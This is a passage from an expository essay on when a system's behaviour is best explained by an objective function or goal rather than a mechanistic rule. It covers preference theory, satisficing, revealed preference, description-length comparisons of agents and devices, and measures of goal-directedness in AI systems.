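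A system can also minimise or maximise a function without having goals. In *Maximum Principles in Analytical Economics*, Samuelson (1970) describes Newton's falling apple both as accelerating towards the earth at a constant rate and as following a path that minimises a certain integral over time. Physicists find the integral useful when they change coordinate systems, but Samuelson notes that nobody would be tempted to credit the apple with freedom of choice.

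### Rankings with gaps

Real preferences may be incomplete. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of a person who can't say whether the destruction of the pyramids in Giza would be better or worse than the extinction of the giant panda. More knowledge or reflection fills some of these gaps, but others remain because we have no common measure for the options.

A gap in a ranking is different from a tie. Suppose someone can't decide between a job as a teacher and a job as a nurse. If the jobs were equally good, a small pay rise for teaching would make it the better job. But many people would still be undecided after the rise. For them, teaching is better with the rise than without it, but nursing is not better than, worse than or equal to either.

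No single function reproduces this ranking. If the function gives nursing a higher or lower number than either teaching job, it adds a preference the person doesn't have. So nursing would need the same number as both teaching jobs, which is impossible because the two teaching jobs have different numbers.

One solution is to require less of the function. The better of two ranked options must still have the higher number, but a higher number no longer implies that an option is better. We could give teaching with the rise a 2, teaching without it a 1, and nursing a 3. This respects the one preference the person has. But if we said that the person maximised this function, we would be predicting that they always choose nursing, which nothing in their preferences supports.

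Using several functions represents the ranking more faithfully. We can add a second function that also gives the teaching jobs 2 and 1, but gives nursing 0. One option then counts as at least as good as another only if it scores at least as high on both functions. This reproduces the original ranking exactly. Nishimura and Ok (2018) develop a general theory of this type for preferences that may be neither complete nor transitive. They find that its existence and uniqueness properties parallel those of the classical theory.

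The person now has no single quantity to maximise, so the rule for choosing has to change too. They can choose any option that no other option beats, which excludes teaching without the rise but allows the other two jobs. If they become a nurse, we can say that nothing available was better, but we couldn't have predicted that they would choose nursing over teaching with the rise.

Even this weaker principle requires the preferences to have some order. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes someone choosing among three boxes of Christmas ornaments, each with a red, a green and a blue ball. The person prefers box 1 to box 2 because of the red ball, box 2 to box 3 because of the green ball, and box 3 to box 1 because of the blue ball. Whichever box they consider, they prefer another, so their preferences don't help them decide which to take.

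People also disagree about whether a sensible agent would have gaps in its preferences. In *Why Not Subagents?*, John returns to an example from an earlier essay, in which an agent won't swap an anchovy pizza for a mushroom one, or a mushroom pizza for an anchovy one. No utility function over toppings describes this agent. John had thought that such preferences need not harm the agent, but now holds that they imply a dominated strategy, meaning that another strategy would serve the agent better by its own preferences.

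Gaps in preferences can cause a loss. The job seeker might swap teaching with the rise for nursing, since neither is better, and later swap nursing for teaching without the rise, ending up worse off than at the start. They could avoid this by refusing every swap that isn't an improvement, as the pizza agent does. These arguments are about whether incomplete preferences are wise. They don't show that people's preferences are complete, though people who noticed such losses might start to fill the gaps.

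### Options that are good enough

Simon's chess players, who stop at a move that is good enough, relax the principle of selection instead of the ranking. Tyson (2005), in *Axiomatic Foundations for Satisficing Behavior*, writes this as a condition on each option $x$ in a menu $A$:

$$f(x) \ge \theta(A).$$

Here $f$ is a utility function and $\theta(A)$ is a threshold no higher than the highest utility on the menu. The agent may choose any option that meets the threshold. Maximising is the special case in which the threshold equals the highest utility.

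If the threshold is the same for every menu, satisficing is not a real alternative to maximising. We can define a function that is 1 for every option that is good enough and 0 for the rest. As long as at least one option is good enough, the satisficer maximises this function.

But this doesn't work when the threshold depends on the menu. Tyson gives an example with four options, $w$, $x$, $y$ and $z$, whose utilities are 0, 1, 2 and 3. Three of the menus are:

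| Menu | Threshold | Acceptable options |
|---|---|---|
| $w, x, y, z$ | 1 | $x, y, z$ |
| $x, y, z$ | 3 | $z$ |
| $x, y$ | 1 | $x, y$ |

When $w$ is on the menu, the agent may choose $x$, $y$ or $z$. Removing $w$, which the agent would never have chosen, makes $x$ and $y$ unacceptable. An agent that always maximises a fixed function over the four options cannot choose this way, because an option that has the highest value on a large menu also has the highest value on any smaller menu that includes it.

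In Tyson's interpretation, complicated menus prevent the agent from perceiving all of its own preferences. With three options it notices that $z$ is better than $x$, but with four it doesn't. If it notices a preference on a large menu, it also notices it on a smaller one.

People may also fail to notice differences between the options themselves. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes 1,000 cups of coffee, the first with no sugar and each later cup with one more grain than the one before. A person who dislikes sugar can't taste the difference between neighbouring cups but clearly prefers the first cup to the last, so their indifference isn't transitive. We can represent this with a utility function and a minimum difference they can detect. If that minimum is, say, more than 50 grains, they may choose any cup with 0 to 50 grains.

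In both examples, the agent has a utility function but does not maximise it, so that function isn't an objective function. A theorist could write down an objective that takes the option and the menu as inputs and gives 1 for every acceptable choice. Like the utility that rewards a system for following its own rule, this objective would only repeat what we already know about the agent's choices.

Giving up maximisation also makes the explanation less specific. On Tyson's four-option menu, satisficing excludes only $w$. To predict which of the other three the agent will choose, we might need to know the order in which it looks at them, which is the kind of detail a state-change rule provides.

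### Starting from choices alone

Revealed preference theory starts with choices and derives the ranking from them, the reverse of the order used so far. In 1938, Samuelson proposed "dropping off the last vestiges of the utility analysis" and basing the theory of consumers on their choices (quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy).

In his 1970 lecture, Samuelson recalls that utility theory had been in danger of becoming a tautology. Economists claimed that people maximise their utility, but when asked what utility was, they could only reply that people would not have acted as they did unless doing so gave them the most satisfaction. Samuelson wanted to know which purchases, if any, would show that a consumer was not maximising utility.

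He realised that two purchases can be enough. Suppose that a shopper buys the following:

| | Price of bread | Price of cheese | Purchase | Cost | Cost of the other week's basket |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Week 1 | 1 | 2 | 2 bread, 4 cheese | 10 | 8 |
| Week 2 | 2 | 1 | 4 bread, 2 cheese | 10 | 8 |

In each week, the shopper could have bought the other week's basket and had money left over. If the shopper maximises utility and always prefers more food to less, then each basket must be better than the other, which is impossible. Samuelson's weak axiom of revealed preference rules out such pairs of purchases. If $q$ and $q'$ are different baskets bought at prices $p$ and $p'$, then

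$$p \cdot q' \le p \cdot q \quad \text{implies} \quad p' \cdot q > p' \cdot q'.$$

In words, if the consumer could have afforded $q'$ when buying $q$, then $q$ must have been too expensive when the consumer bought $q'$.

This is enough for two goods. With three or more, a consumer can choose A over B, B over C and C over A, or go round a longer circle, even though no two purchases contradict each other. Samuelson conjectured that also ruling out these circles would guarantee that some utility function fits the purchases. He couldn't prove it, even with help from leading mathematicians, and left it out of the published paper.

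In 1950, Houthakker proved that, under standard technical assumptions, consumers behave exactly as if they were maximising a utility function if and only if their purchases satisfy what economists now call the strong axiom of revealed preference. The axiom and utility maximisation therefore have the same implications for demand. Samuelson had stopped assuming a utility function, but Houthakker's theorem derived one from the axiom. According to *Houthakker and Ville's contributions to demand theory*, Jean Ville had already found a one-page proof independently, but most economists overlooked it.

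Economists and philosophers still disagree about what this achieved. Wong, in *Foundations of Paul Samuelson's Revealed Preference Theory*, disputes that the programme was completed and that Samuelson's contributions to it are consistent with one another. Hands (2014), in *Paul Samuelson and Revealed Preference Theory*, argues that revealed preference is a broad framework that includes several quite different theories.

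Philosophers mostly object that revealed preference cannot explain choices. If preferring coffee to tea just means choosing coffee when tea is available, then saying that someone prefers coffee doesn't explain why they chose it. Choices also depend on beliefs. A shopper who buys decaffeinated coffee after misreading the label has not revealed a preference for it. For reasons like these, the philosopher Daniel Hausman treats a preference as a mental state in which a person judges one option better than another, all things considered.

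In *Folk Psychology and the Interpretation of Decision Theory*, Thoma (2021) defends the view that preferences are patterns of choice. People choose out of habit, on impulse or after long deliberation, and economists have successfully applied decision theory to rats and pigeons as well. If preferences are only patterns of choice, the theory can cover all of these cases without taking a position on the psychology behind them.

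Thoma also argues that the preferences in decision theory are too detailed to be ordinary mental states. To interpret someone's choices as consistent, a theorist may have to attribute to them a preference for coffee in the morning when they aren't running late and there is enough left for a flatmate. Few people form a preference like that before they pour a cup. We would ordinarily say that the person wanted coffee, and Thoma thinks that patterns of choice are useful evidence for simpler desires like this.

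Houthakker's theorem can't resolve this dispute, because it shows only that the two theories are consistent with the same purchases, and the dispute is about what causes those purchases. Thoma accepts that theorists must describe a person's options to fit the person's beliefs, so even this version of revealed preference doesn't rely on choices alone.

### Desires, facts and reasons

The everyday explanation of why someone drank coffee is that they wanted coffee, believed that the cup in front of them contained it, and so drank from it. On the standard philosophical account, this desire and belief are both the causes of the action and the person's reasons for it. The explanation doesn't require choice theory's menu of options, its ranking of them, or the claim that the person did the best thing available.

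Other accounts leave out even the mental states. On the teleological account that Peters discusses, the woman runs because the train is leaving, running will help her catch it, and catching the train to work is a good thing to do. These are all facts about the world that favour running. Defenders of this account say we explain most actions this way. For example, a baker gets up at three because the bread has to be ready by seven.

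The teleological account arose partly from the test with Sally and her marble. Three-year-olds say that Sally will look where the marble now is. Defenders of the account think children say this because she has good reason to look there. Children get the answer right from about the age of four.

The account has trouble with actions based on false beliefs. When Sally looks in an empty box, no fact counts in favour of looking there. Defenders of the account reply that people can take up Sally's perspective and see what would seem to be a good reason from there, without attributing a belief to her. Peters doubts that adults explain actions this way. It sounds very odd to say that a woman is running because that's the way to catch the train, but that she doesn't believe it is. This suggests that when adults mention only the facts, they assume the agent believes them.

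Peters's argument is convincing about adults, but it doesn't help defenders of objective functions, because neither the belief-desire account nor the teleological account involves maximising anything.

The philosopher Scott Sehon, whose view Stoutland discusses in *Common sense psychology and scientific explanation*, explains actions by their purposes, as when Joan goes to the kitchen to get a glass of wine. Sehon assumes that agents act in ways appropriate to their goals and that these goals have value from the agent's point of view. To find out which goal an agent has, he asks what the agent would have done if the action had served one goal but harmed another.

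Stoutland replies that people often act for a reason without aiming at any further result. If a friend waves from across the street, I might wave back simply because they waved. Stoutland thinks it distorts the explanation to say that my goal is to be friendly, since I am responding to something that has already happened. On this view, an explanation of an action needs at least a reason.

However, a reason for doing something is not always a reason for doing it instead of something else. Joan's desire for wine explains why she went to the kitchen, but not why she chose wine over beer. If she also wanted to stay with her guests, we would need to know why the wine mattered more to her. Answering Sehon's question about conflicting goals already requires this kind of comparison.

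### Trade-offs and gambles

Defenders of objective functions can argue that numbers become necessary as soon as goals conflict. *Reasoning about agents* considers someone deciding whether to contribute to a public good. Contributing has a cost and makes almost no difference to whether the good is provided, so the person doesn't contribute. If the person also cares about fairness, they may contribute, because not contributing would take unfair advantage of others. The essay then allows trade-offs, so fairness sometimes outweighs the cost and sometimes doesn't. The explanation now fits either decision, so we can't use it to predict which one the person will make.

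But we need only a ranking to make a prediction. If we know how the person ranks each combination of cost and unfairness, we can predict every choice in which the outcomes are certain. We could use the theorem above to turn this ranking into a utility function, but the sizes of the numbers would still mean nothing.

Maximisation makes more of a difference when the goal is already a quantity, such as profit. Samuelson considers a firm that buys many inputs, including fertiliser and, for the sake of the example, caviar. Let $\Pi(p)$ be the highest profit the firm can make when input prices are $p$. If the price of an input rises slightly, the maximum profit falls in proportion to the amount $v_i$ that the firm buys, so $v_i = -\partial \Pi / \partial p_i$. The order of differentiation doesn't matter, and therefore

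$$\frac{\partial v_i}{\partial p_j} = \frac{\partial v_j}{\partial p_i}.$$

If a rise in the price of fertiliser makes a profit-maximising firm buy more caviar, then a rise in the price of caviar must make it buy more fertiliser. Samuelson could predict the second effect without having observed it. The prediction does not follow merely from the firm's wanting to make money, because a firm that settled for a satisfactory profit might not behave this way.

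Risk is a more general problem for anyone who wants to avoid numbers. Suppose our traveller can take a bus now or wait for a train that has a 60 per cent chance of running. If the train doesn't run, the traveller will have to walk. The ranking of train, bus and walking doesn't determine this choice. The standard method is to multiply the utility of each outcome by its probability and add the results. The counting function gives waiting $0.6 \times 3 + 0.4 \times 1 = 2.2$, which is more than the 2 for the bus. The other function gives waiting $0.6 \times 10 + 0.4 \times 0 = 6$, which is less than the 9 for the bus. The two functions give the same predictions for every choice without risk, but here the first predicts waiting and the second predicts the bus.

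We can choose between them by observing how the traveller responds to different risks. Let the train have a utility of 1 and walking a utility of 0. If the traveller is indifferent between the bus and a gamble with a 75 per cent chance of the train and a 25 per cent chance of walking, then the bus has a utility of 0.75. Unlike the earlier numbers, this one adds information to the ranking.

A number is not necessarily an objective function, though. The rule "wait only if the chance of a train is above 75 per cent" predicts the same decision. The function is more useful for other gambles. Suppose the traveller must choose between a 50 per cent chance of the bus and a 40 per cent chance of the train, and will have to walk if the chosen one doesn't come. The rule doesn't cover this choice, but the function gives $0.5 \times 0.75 = 0.375$ for the bus and 0.4 for the train, so it predicts that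 the traveller will choose the chance of the train.

Predictions of this kind often fail. In an experiment that Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky published in 1979, 80 per cent of participants preferred a guaranteed 3,000 Israeli pounds to an 80 per cent chance of 4,000. But 65 per cent preferred a 20 per cent chance of 4,000 to a 25 per cent chance of 3,000. If winning nothing has a utility of 0, the first preference requires $u(3000) > 0.8\,u(4000)$. The second requires $0.25\,u(3000) < 0.2\,u(4000)$, or $u(3000) < 0.8\,u(4000)$, so no utility function satisfies both conditions.

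Kahneman and Tversky kept the numbers but changed the formula to give extra weight to sure outcomes. We can also explain both preferences by the fact that participants could be sure of winning in the first choice but not in the second. This is a good explanation of why so many of them switched, and it doesn't involve maximising anything. But we can't use it to predict whether they would have given up a certain 3,000 for a 95 per cent chance of 4,000, because we would need to know how much they valued certainty.

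## Which description of the behaviour is shorter

A state-change rule and an objective function can both fit any deterministic behaviour, so one proposal is to choose whichever gives the shorter description. The description must contain everything a reader needs to reconstruct the behaviour, including corrections to the explanation's errors and any details it leaves open. For Dennett's pictures of black and white bars, for example, it would include a list of the dots that don't match the bar pattern.

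### Stones, thermostats and Go

Orseau, McGill and Legg (2018) turned this proposal into a calculation in *Agents and Devices*. Describing a system as a "device" means mapping its inputs directly to its outputs, while describing it as an "agent" means naming a function that it optimises. They then calculate how plausible each description is, given what the system has done.

They begin with three examples from Dennett. An observer could say that a falling stone wants to reach the ground, but would then have to explain why it follows a parabola, which Newton's laws predict directly. A thermostat is a borderline case, because "start heating if the temperature is too low" is about as simple as "keep the temperature close to the target". The third example is a game-playing computer, for which they use AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go program. Its policy network, a neural network that picks moves from the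 current position, plays well even without searching ahead. Describing this network as a device means listing a huge number of apparently arbitrary weights, but it takes only a few words to say that it wants to win at Go.

The result for the stone depends on which goal the observer has in mind. The integral Samuelson mentioned when discussing the falling apple does imply a parabola, and it is about as short as Newton's laws, so with that objective the stone would also be a borderline case.

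The goal of winning at Go also leaves something out, because it doesn't tell us which moves the network makes when it plays badly. Suppose that every position has 200 legal moves, that the network finds the single best one 80 per cent of the time, and that its errors are spread evenly over the rest. For an observer who knows the goal and can work out the best move, recording the actual move takes on average

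$$0.8\log_2\frac{1}{0.8} + 0.2\log_2\frac{199}{0.2} \approx 2.25 \text{ bits},$$

compared with 7.6 bits for someone who knows only which moves are legal. The weights determine the move exactly, so they need no list of exceptions. If it takes 100 million bits to state the weights, the goal gives the shorter description for up to about 44 million moves, and the weights give the shorter one after that. The answer can therefore change as the record grows, even though the network stays the same.

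### Two mixtures and Bayes's rule

An observer usually doesn't know which rule or goal to consider, so Orseau and colleagues average over many. Let $x$ be the inputs a system has received and $y$ its outputs. The device mixture and the agent mixture are

$$M_d(y \mid x) = \sum_d w_d\, d(y \mid x), \qquad M_g(y \mid x) = \sum_u w_u\, \pi_u(y \mid x).$$

Here $d(y \mid x)$ is the probability that device $d$ would produce these outputs, and $\pi_u(y \mid x)$ is the same probability for an agent with utility function $u$. The weights $w$ in each mixture add up to 1 and represent how plausible each candidate was beforehand. The agents can make mistakes. At each step, an agent takes one of the best actions with probability $1-\varepsilon$ and some other action with probability $\varepsilon$, and the calculation averages over all values of $\varepsilon$ from 0 to 1.

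If the observer starts out thinking that devices and agents are equally likely, Bayes's rule gives

$$P(\text{agent} \mid x, y) = \frac{M_g(y \mid x)}{M_g(y \mid x) + M_d(y \mid x)}.$$

This is also a comparison of description lengths, because the best code for an event of probability $p$ uses about $-\log_2 p$ bits. Orseau and colleagues report the negative natural logarithm of each mixture's probability, which gives the length in nats (one nat is about 1.44 bits). A lower number means a shorter description. The weights determine the length needed to state the explanation, and the probabilities $d$ and $\pi_u$ determine the length needed to describe the behaviour once the explanation is known.

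### Results from a grid world

The method was tested on a triangle that moves up, down, left and right in a grid with walls and four coloured balloons. The agent mixture contains four goals, one for reaching each balloon. A device responds only to its last action and to what is in front of it, which can be a wall, an empty cell or a balloon of one of the four colours, so there are $4 \times 6 = 24$ possible contexts.

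The device mixture learns from repetition. It gives each action a probability of 1/4 in a new context, and if the same action has followed all $n$ earlier occurrences of a context, it gives that action a probability of $(n+1)/(n+4)$. Six identical responses in one context therefore take $\ln 84$, or about 4.4 nats, to encode. If the triangle circles for 25 steps and meets four contexts six or seven times each, the total is about 18.1 nats, close to the 18.01 in the paper.

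For an agent that makes no mistakes, the main costs are naming the goal and choosing between equally good moves. Take a direct route of 19 steps, ten of which offer two equally good moves. Its probability under the agent mixture is about

$$\frac{1}{4} \times \frac{1}{20} \times \frac{1}{2^{10}} = \frac{1}{81{,}920},$$

or 11.3 nats. The 1/4 is for the goal, the 1/20 comes from averaging over error rates, and the last factor is for the ties.

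These are the results, with the odds they imply if the two mixtures start out equally likely:

| Behaviour | Device | Agent | Odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Circling | 18.01 | 37.48 | 290 million to 1 for device |
| Heading straight for a balloon | 18.16 | 11.31 | 940 to 1 for agent |
| Taking a poor route to a balloon | 83.53 | 72.04 | 98,000 to 1 for agent |
| Following walls | 20.09 | 45.55 | 110 billion to 1 for device |
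| Switching goals, if agents may switch | 64.49 | 30.30 | 700 trillion to 1 for agent |
| Switching goals, if agents may not switch | 64.49 | 92.14 | 1 trillion to 1 for device |
| Moving at random | 141.64 | 144.11 | 12 to 1 for device |

The odds are $e$ raised to the power of the difference. For the triangle that heads straight for a balloon, the difference is 6.85 nats, so the odds are $e^{6.85}$, or about 940 to 1. An observer who initially thought devices were 1,000 times as common as agents would be undecided after seeing this run.

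Most of the results match what people would probably say. A rule for turning when there is a wall in front covers what the wall-follower does, though an observer might say that it wants to avoid walls. The triangle on the poor route took 66 steps when 36 would have been enough. It still counts as an agent because the balloon was hard to reach, and simple reactions explain its path even less well than a goal does.

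In the switching run, the triangle sets off towards one balloon, turns back before reaching it and goes to another. A fixed goal explains this very badly, so Orseau and colleagues also used agents that can change goals, with a probability of $1/(t+1)$ at step $t$. Such agents are unlikely to explain every behaviour. A change of goal at step 20 adds about 4.4 nats to the description, while stating one of four moves adds 1.4, so attributing a new goal to the triangle at every step would not shorten the description.

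The method assumes that one of the two mixtures is right, so it can strongly favour one even when both explain a run poorly. Listing the random run's 100 moves one by one takes $100 \ln 4$, or 138.6 nats, which is less than either mixture needs. Bayes's rule still gives a 92 per cent probability that the triangle is a device.

### Four goals and 280 trillion rules

There are $4^{24}$, or about 280 trillion, deterministic rules for the devices, but only four goals for the agents. The devices are at less of a disadvantage than these counts suggest, because the device mixture is penalised only for the contexts that the triangle actually meets. The short list of goals still helps the agents. If the observer had considered about 3,800 equally likely goals, and none of the extra ones had fitted the straight run to the balloon, the agent's advantage would have disappeared.

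Adding a single goal can reverse a result. Suppose a fifth goal rewards the triangle for each step around its circle, so that every move in the circling run is the single best move. The run's probability under the agent mixture is then at least $1/5 \times 1/26$, which gives a description length of at most 4.9 nats instead of 37.48. The odds change from 290 million to 1 for the device to about 500,000 to 1 for the agent. Adding this goal after watching the triangle would be cheating, but the method doesn't determine which goals were reasonable to include beforehand. McGregor and colleagues contrast their own work with attempts to distinguish agents from non-agents empirically, which require both classes to be well defined already.

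The agents also have more information than the devices. The program works out the best moves from a complete map of the grid, while a device has no information about its own position. Neither description's length includes the map.

Xu and Rivera (2024), in *Towards Measuring Goal-Directedness in AI Systems*, allow for any possible goal by drawing reward functions at random and finding the optimal policy for each. They score a policy by dividing its probability of coming up this way by its probability of coming up when policies themselves are drawn at random. This is the same kind of ratio as the odds in the grid world. In environments where each action led to random states, they drew 10,000 reward functions, and the most common optimal policy came up only one to three times. The ratio is then close to 1 for every policy, so being optimal for some reward is no evidence of having a goal.

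The results were better in environments where each action had a fixed effect and the system could always stay where it was. Optimal policies stayed put less often than random ones, and a simple classifier could use this to help tell them apart. Xu and Rivera also tried to favour simple goals by rewarding only a few transitions, but in these environments their classifiers couldn't tell policies that were optimal for these rewards from policies that were optimal for rewards on every transition.

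### Rewriting an agent as a device

A more principled way to choose the classes is to include every computer program as a device and give a program of $\ell$ bits a weight of $2^{-\ell}$, so that shorter programs get more weight. Ray Solomonoff introduced this kind of universal prior in the 1960s. However, including every program means that for any agent whose behaviour a computer can calculate, there is a device that behaves the same way.

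The imitation uses an interpreter, a single program that reads a utility function and calculates what an agent with that function would do. If the interpreter is $c$ bits long, then for every utility function $u$,

$$\text{length of the shortest equivalent device} \le \ell(u) + c.$$

Suppose that a goal takes 100 bits to state, the interpreter takes 2,000, and a table of the system's responses would take a million. An observer can describe the system as a device without using the table, because a device that combines the interpreter and the goal takes only 2,100 bits. The evidence can therefore favour the agent description by at most 2,000 bits, no matter how complicated the behaviour is or how long the record.

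The bound still allows odds of $2^{2000}$ to 1, but it prevents the agent's advantage from growing indefinitely as behaviour becomes more complicated. AlphaGo is a misleading example because, although its weights are very long, a short program could play Go perfectly by searching every possible continuation, given unlimited time.

A similar bound holds in the other direction, because the utility function that rewards a system for following its own rule is only a fixed number of bits longer than the rule. So with a universal prior on both sides, the shortest descriptions in the two formats differ in length by at most a constant.

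The rewritten agent is a state-change rule in form, but its program still contains the whole utility function, so its success would be a poor argument against explaining its behaviour by goals.

### Charging for computation

The searching Go program is short but too slow to run, so the natural response is to penalise programs for their running time. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, describe two ways to do this. One adds the logarithm of the running time to the program's length, and the other adds the running time itself. In the corridor with thirty switches, a planner that performed one operation for each state would need about 4.3 billion operations. This would add 32 bits to its length under the first method and about 4.3 billion under the second.

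Orseau and colleagues suggest a "speed prior" for devices, which gives slow programs less weight. A device can then no longer substitute for a goal by using a short interpreter that plans at length. But agents are still not penalised for the time they spend planning, so if any device can be rewritten as an agent, everything may look like an agent. As a possible remedy, they propose giving a goal of $\ell$ bits a weight of $2^{-2\ell}$ instead of $2^{-\ell}$, which counts each bit twice.

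An example with invented numbers shows when this would work. Suppose a rule takes 1,000 bits to state, plus 32 for its running time, and the utility that rewards following it takes 1,010 bits. This artificial goal has a lower total than the rule, 1,010 bits against 1,032, but doubling it to 2,020 makes the rule's total lower. If running time added 4.3 billion bits, however, the artificial goal would have the lower total even after doubling. Doubling also affects genuine goals, so a 600-bit goal that implied the same behaviour would count as 1,200 bits and be rejected in favour of the rule, although its description is much shorter.

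It is hard to say in general whether planning should count towards a description's length, because some observers can see a good move at a glance and others have to search for it. Orseau and colleagues accept this dependence on the observer and mention that a prior could account for the observer's computational limits and background knowledge.

### The telos measure

An explanation can be unsatisfactory because it makes false predictions, takes too long to state, or rules out too little. For example, an objective that is zero everywhere is very short but rules out nothing. The grid-world method handles this by dividing the probability among equally good actions. Each of the four moves then gets a probability of 1/4, so the objective does not shorten the observer's description of the behaviour.

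*Adaptation Executors and the Telos Margin* deals with the same problem by adding a charge to the length of the objective. The essay defines a system's "telos" (Greek for purpose or end) as the amount by which a purpose shortens the description of its behaviour. In symbols, this is roughly

$$\text{telos}(\pi) = K(\pi) + C - \min_u \left[\, \ell(u) + s(\pi, u) \,\right].$$

$K(\pi)$ is the length of the shortest program that produces the behaviour $\pi$, and $\ell(u)$ is the length of a utility function $u$ that $\pi$ maximises. The term $s(\pi,u)$ is the number of bits needed to pick out $\pi$ from all the behaviours that maximise $u$. The constant $C$ is the number of bits needed to turn a rule into a utility function that rewards following it, and adding it keeps the result from being negative.

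Suppose the behaviour program is 10,000 bits long. The zero utility might take 10 bits to state, but every behaviour maximises it, so picking out the actual behaviour takes nearly 10,000 more. A utility that rewards following the program takes $10{,}000 + C$ bits to state, and picking out the behaviour then takes almost no more. Suppose instead that a 300-bit goal leaves 64 equally probable behaviours. Picking out one of them takes 6 bits, so the total is 306 bits and the telos is $9{,}694 + C$ bits.

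The essay also assumes that the system predicts its environment by Solomonoff induction, which uses the universal prior and updates it by Bayes's rule. The theorist therefore can't choose a convenient environment model, which excludes the contrived environments that McGregor and colleagues used to make every deterministic policy uniquely optimal.

The essay's example of high telos is an imaginary AI that makes as many paperclips as possible. Its responses to obstacles are extremely varied, but a program for recognising paperclips is short. A pocket calculator has low telos because its only plausible goal is to give the right answer to each calculation, and describing that goal takes as long as describing the calculator's behaviour.

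The interpreter is a problem for the paperclip example. If a computer could work out the optimal behaviour from the utility function, the shortest program for the AI would be a planner plus a paperclip counter, and the telos could be no larger than the length of the planner plus a constant. No computer can do Solomonoff induction exactly, so this shortcut isn't available for a perfect paperclip maximiser. But for the same reason, no real AI could be perfect. The telos measure counts only utility functions that the system maximises exactly, so a single bad decision about paperclips would rule out the short goal.

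Vanessa Kosoy (2023), in *The learning theoretic agenda status 2023*, proposes a related measure that allows for mistakes. As Xu and Rivera state it, the measure is the length of the shortest program that does at least as well as the system on a given utility function, minus the length of that utility function and the accompanying prior beliefs. The system's score is the largest difference for any choice of utility function and beliefs. Suppose a system makes only 70 per cent as many paperclips as it could. If no program shorter than 4,000 bits makes that many, and the goal and beliefs take 300 bits, the system scores at least 3,700. A utility function that is zero everywhere gives no advantage, because the simplest program does just as well on it.

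A commenter on Kosoy's post objected that some very capable agents would get low scores, because a program that searches explicitly for good actions can be short, and a better approximation may only require increasing the number that sets how long it searches. Kosoy agreed that this was an important problem and called the version with unlimited computation a toy model. A more realistic version would have to count computation as well as program length.

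### Agents that fall short of their goals

A system can have a goal and still be bad at achieving it. The grid-world agents make mistakes only at random, but most real mistakes are more systematic. A weak chess player may overlook the same kind of threat in game after game. An observer who judged the player's goal by results alone might conclude that the player was trying to lose. A description that treats each oversight as a separate accident will be long.

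MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, allow for every level of competence. For each level of success that a system could achieve, they find the most random policy that achieves it, and then use whichever of these policies best predicts the system's behaviour. Their example is a mouse that can go left or right, with cheese on one side. Suppose it goes towards the cheese 80 per cent of the time. The best-fitting policy does the same, and the average logarithm of the probability it gives to the mouse's choice is

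$$0.8 \ln 0.8 + 0.2 \ln 0.2 \approx -0.50.$$

Tossing a coin would give $\ln 0.5 \approx -0.69$, so the mouse scores 0.19. A mouse that always went to the cheese would score 0.69, and one that went there half the time would score 0. A mouse that avoided the cheese 80 per cent of the time would also score 0.19, because avoiding it that often is as unlikely to happen by chance as reaching it that often.

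A score of 0.19 nats is about 0.28 bits, so over 100 choices the goal would save 28 bits. The measure doesn't subtract the length of the goal. When the goal is unknown, the measure uses whichever goal in some class gives the system the highest score. If that class included rewards for following any given policy, every deterministic system would get the highest possible score. The measure compares goals only with random behaviour, so a mouse that followed the rule "walk towards the smell" would also get the highest possible score, even if the rule were the shorter explanation.

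Attributing mistakes to a false belief can sometimes give a shorter description than attributing them to chance. The triangle on the poor route took 30 more steps than necessary. If it had to retrace every wrong step, about 15 of its 66 moves were wrong. Stating which moves these were, and which of three wrong moves it made each time, takes about 50 nats, most of the 72 in the table. If it had instead been following the best route on a map that wrongly showed one wall as open, identifying that cell in a grid of 200 would take only about 5 nats, and the 15 mistakes would need no further explanation. This shorter description would probably also be closer to the truth.

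But if the observer is free to choose how the system plans as well as what it wants, almost any goal will fit. Armstrong and Mindermann divide a policy into a reward function and a planner, which is whatever procedure turns the reward function into behaviour, including all its biases. They then construct three pairs that fit any deterministic policy:

| Reward function | Planner |
|---|---|
| Zero for everything | Ignores the reward and follows the policy |
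| 1 for following the policy, 0 otherwise | Takes the action with the highest immediate reward |
| −1 for following the policy, 0 otherwise | Takes the action with the lowest immediate reward |

Each of these pairs is only slightly longer than the policy itself. No pair that fits can be much shorter than the policy, because running the planner on the reward function is a way of producing the policy. So the three artificial pairs are always among the shortest. Charging for running time doesn't help, since the planner that ignores rewards runs as fast as the original policy. (Both results assume a reasonable programming language. In a suitably contrived language, an observer could write any favourite pair as a single 0.)

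If an observer allows every possible planner, the shortest agent description of any system is about as long as its shortest device description, so comparing their lengths doesn't help the observer choose between them. Orseau and colleagues get definite results partly because they fix the planner in advance. They assume that agents choose the best action apart from random errors, which is a substantial assumption about how goals lead to behaviour.

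Armstrong and Mindermann argue that the description of a person that most of us would accept is longer than the artificial ones. In one experiment, thinking about the last digits of their social security numbers affected how much people would pay for goods. A full account of someone's goals and biases would have to specify how strong this effect is, and why it seems stronger for chocolate than for wine. It would also have to include judgements about which choices are mistakes, and people disagree about these. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that when we judge what people want and how rational they are, we must be making assumptions that we can't learn from behaviour alone.

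Any pair of planner and reward function also has an opposite that is about equally short, because reversing both leaves the behaviour the same. Armstrong and Mindermann give the example of Alice, a poker player who calls with a very strong hand. She may want to win the money and think that her cards are probably better than Bob's. Or she may want to flatter Bob by letting him win, and think from his confident play that he has the one hand that beats hers. Her call fits both explanations, but her algorithm could show which is right. In one version it estimates her chances from the cards and calls if they are good, while in the other it estimates them from Bob's behaviour and calls if they are bad. An observer would have to know her state-change rule, and what its parts stand for, to find out what she wants.

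## Which description still holds when circumstances change

The shortest description of what a system has done may fail as soon as its circumstances change. Someone who drives to work by the same road every day might be following a habit or choosing the fastest route. Both descriptions are short and fit every journey, but they lead to different predictions once roadworks slow that road down. One proposal is therefore to attribute a goal to a system only if the goal predicts what the system does when the results of its actions change.

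### Rocks, firms and mice on ice

*Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) turns this proposal into a definition, in which an agent is a system that would change its policy if its actions affected the world differently. A firm that sets its price to maximise profit would choose another price if it knew its customers had become more sensitive to price. A rock that happens to be the right size to block a pipe would stay the same size if the pipe were wider. The rock may be as good at stopping water as the firm is at making money, so results alone would not distinguish them.

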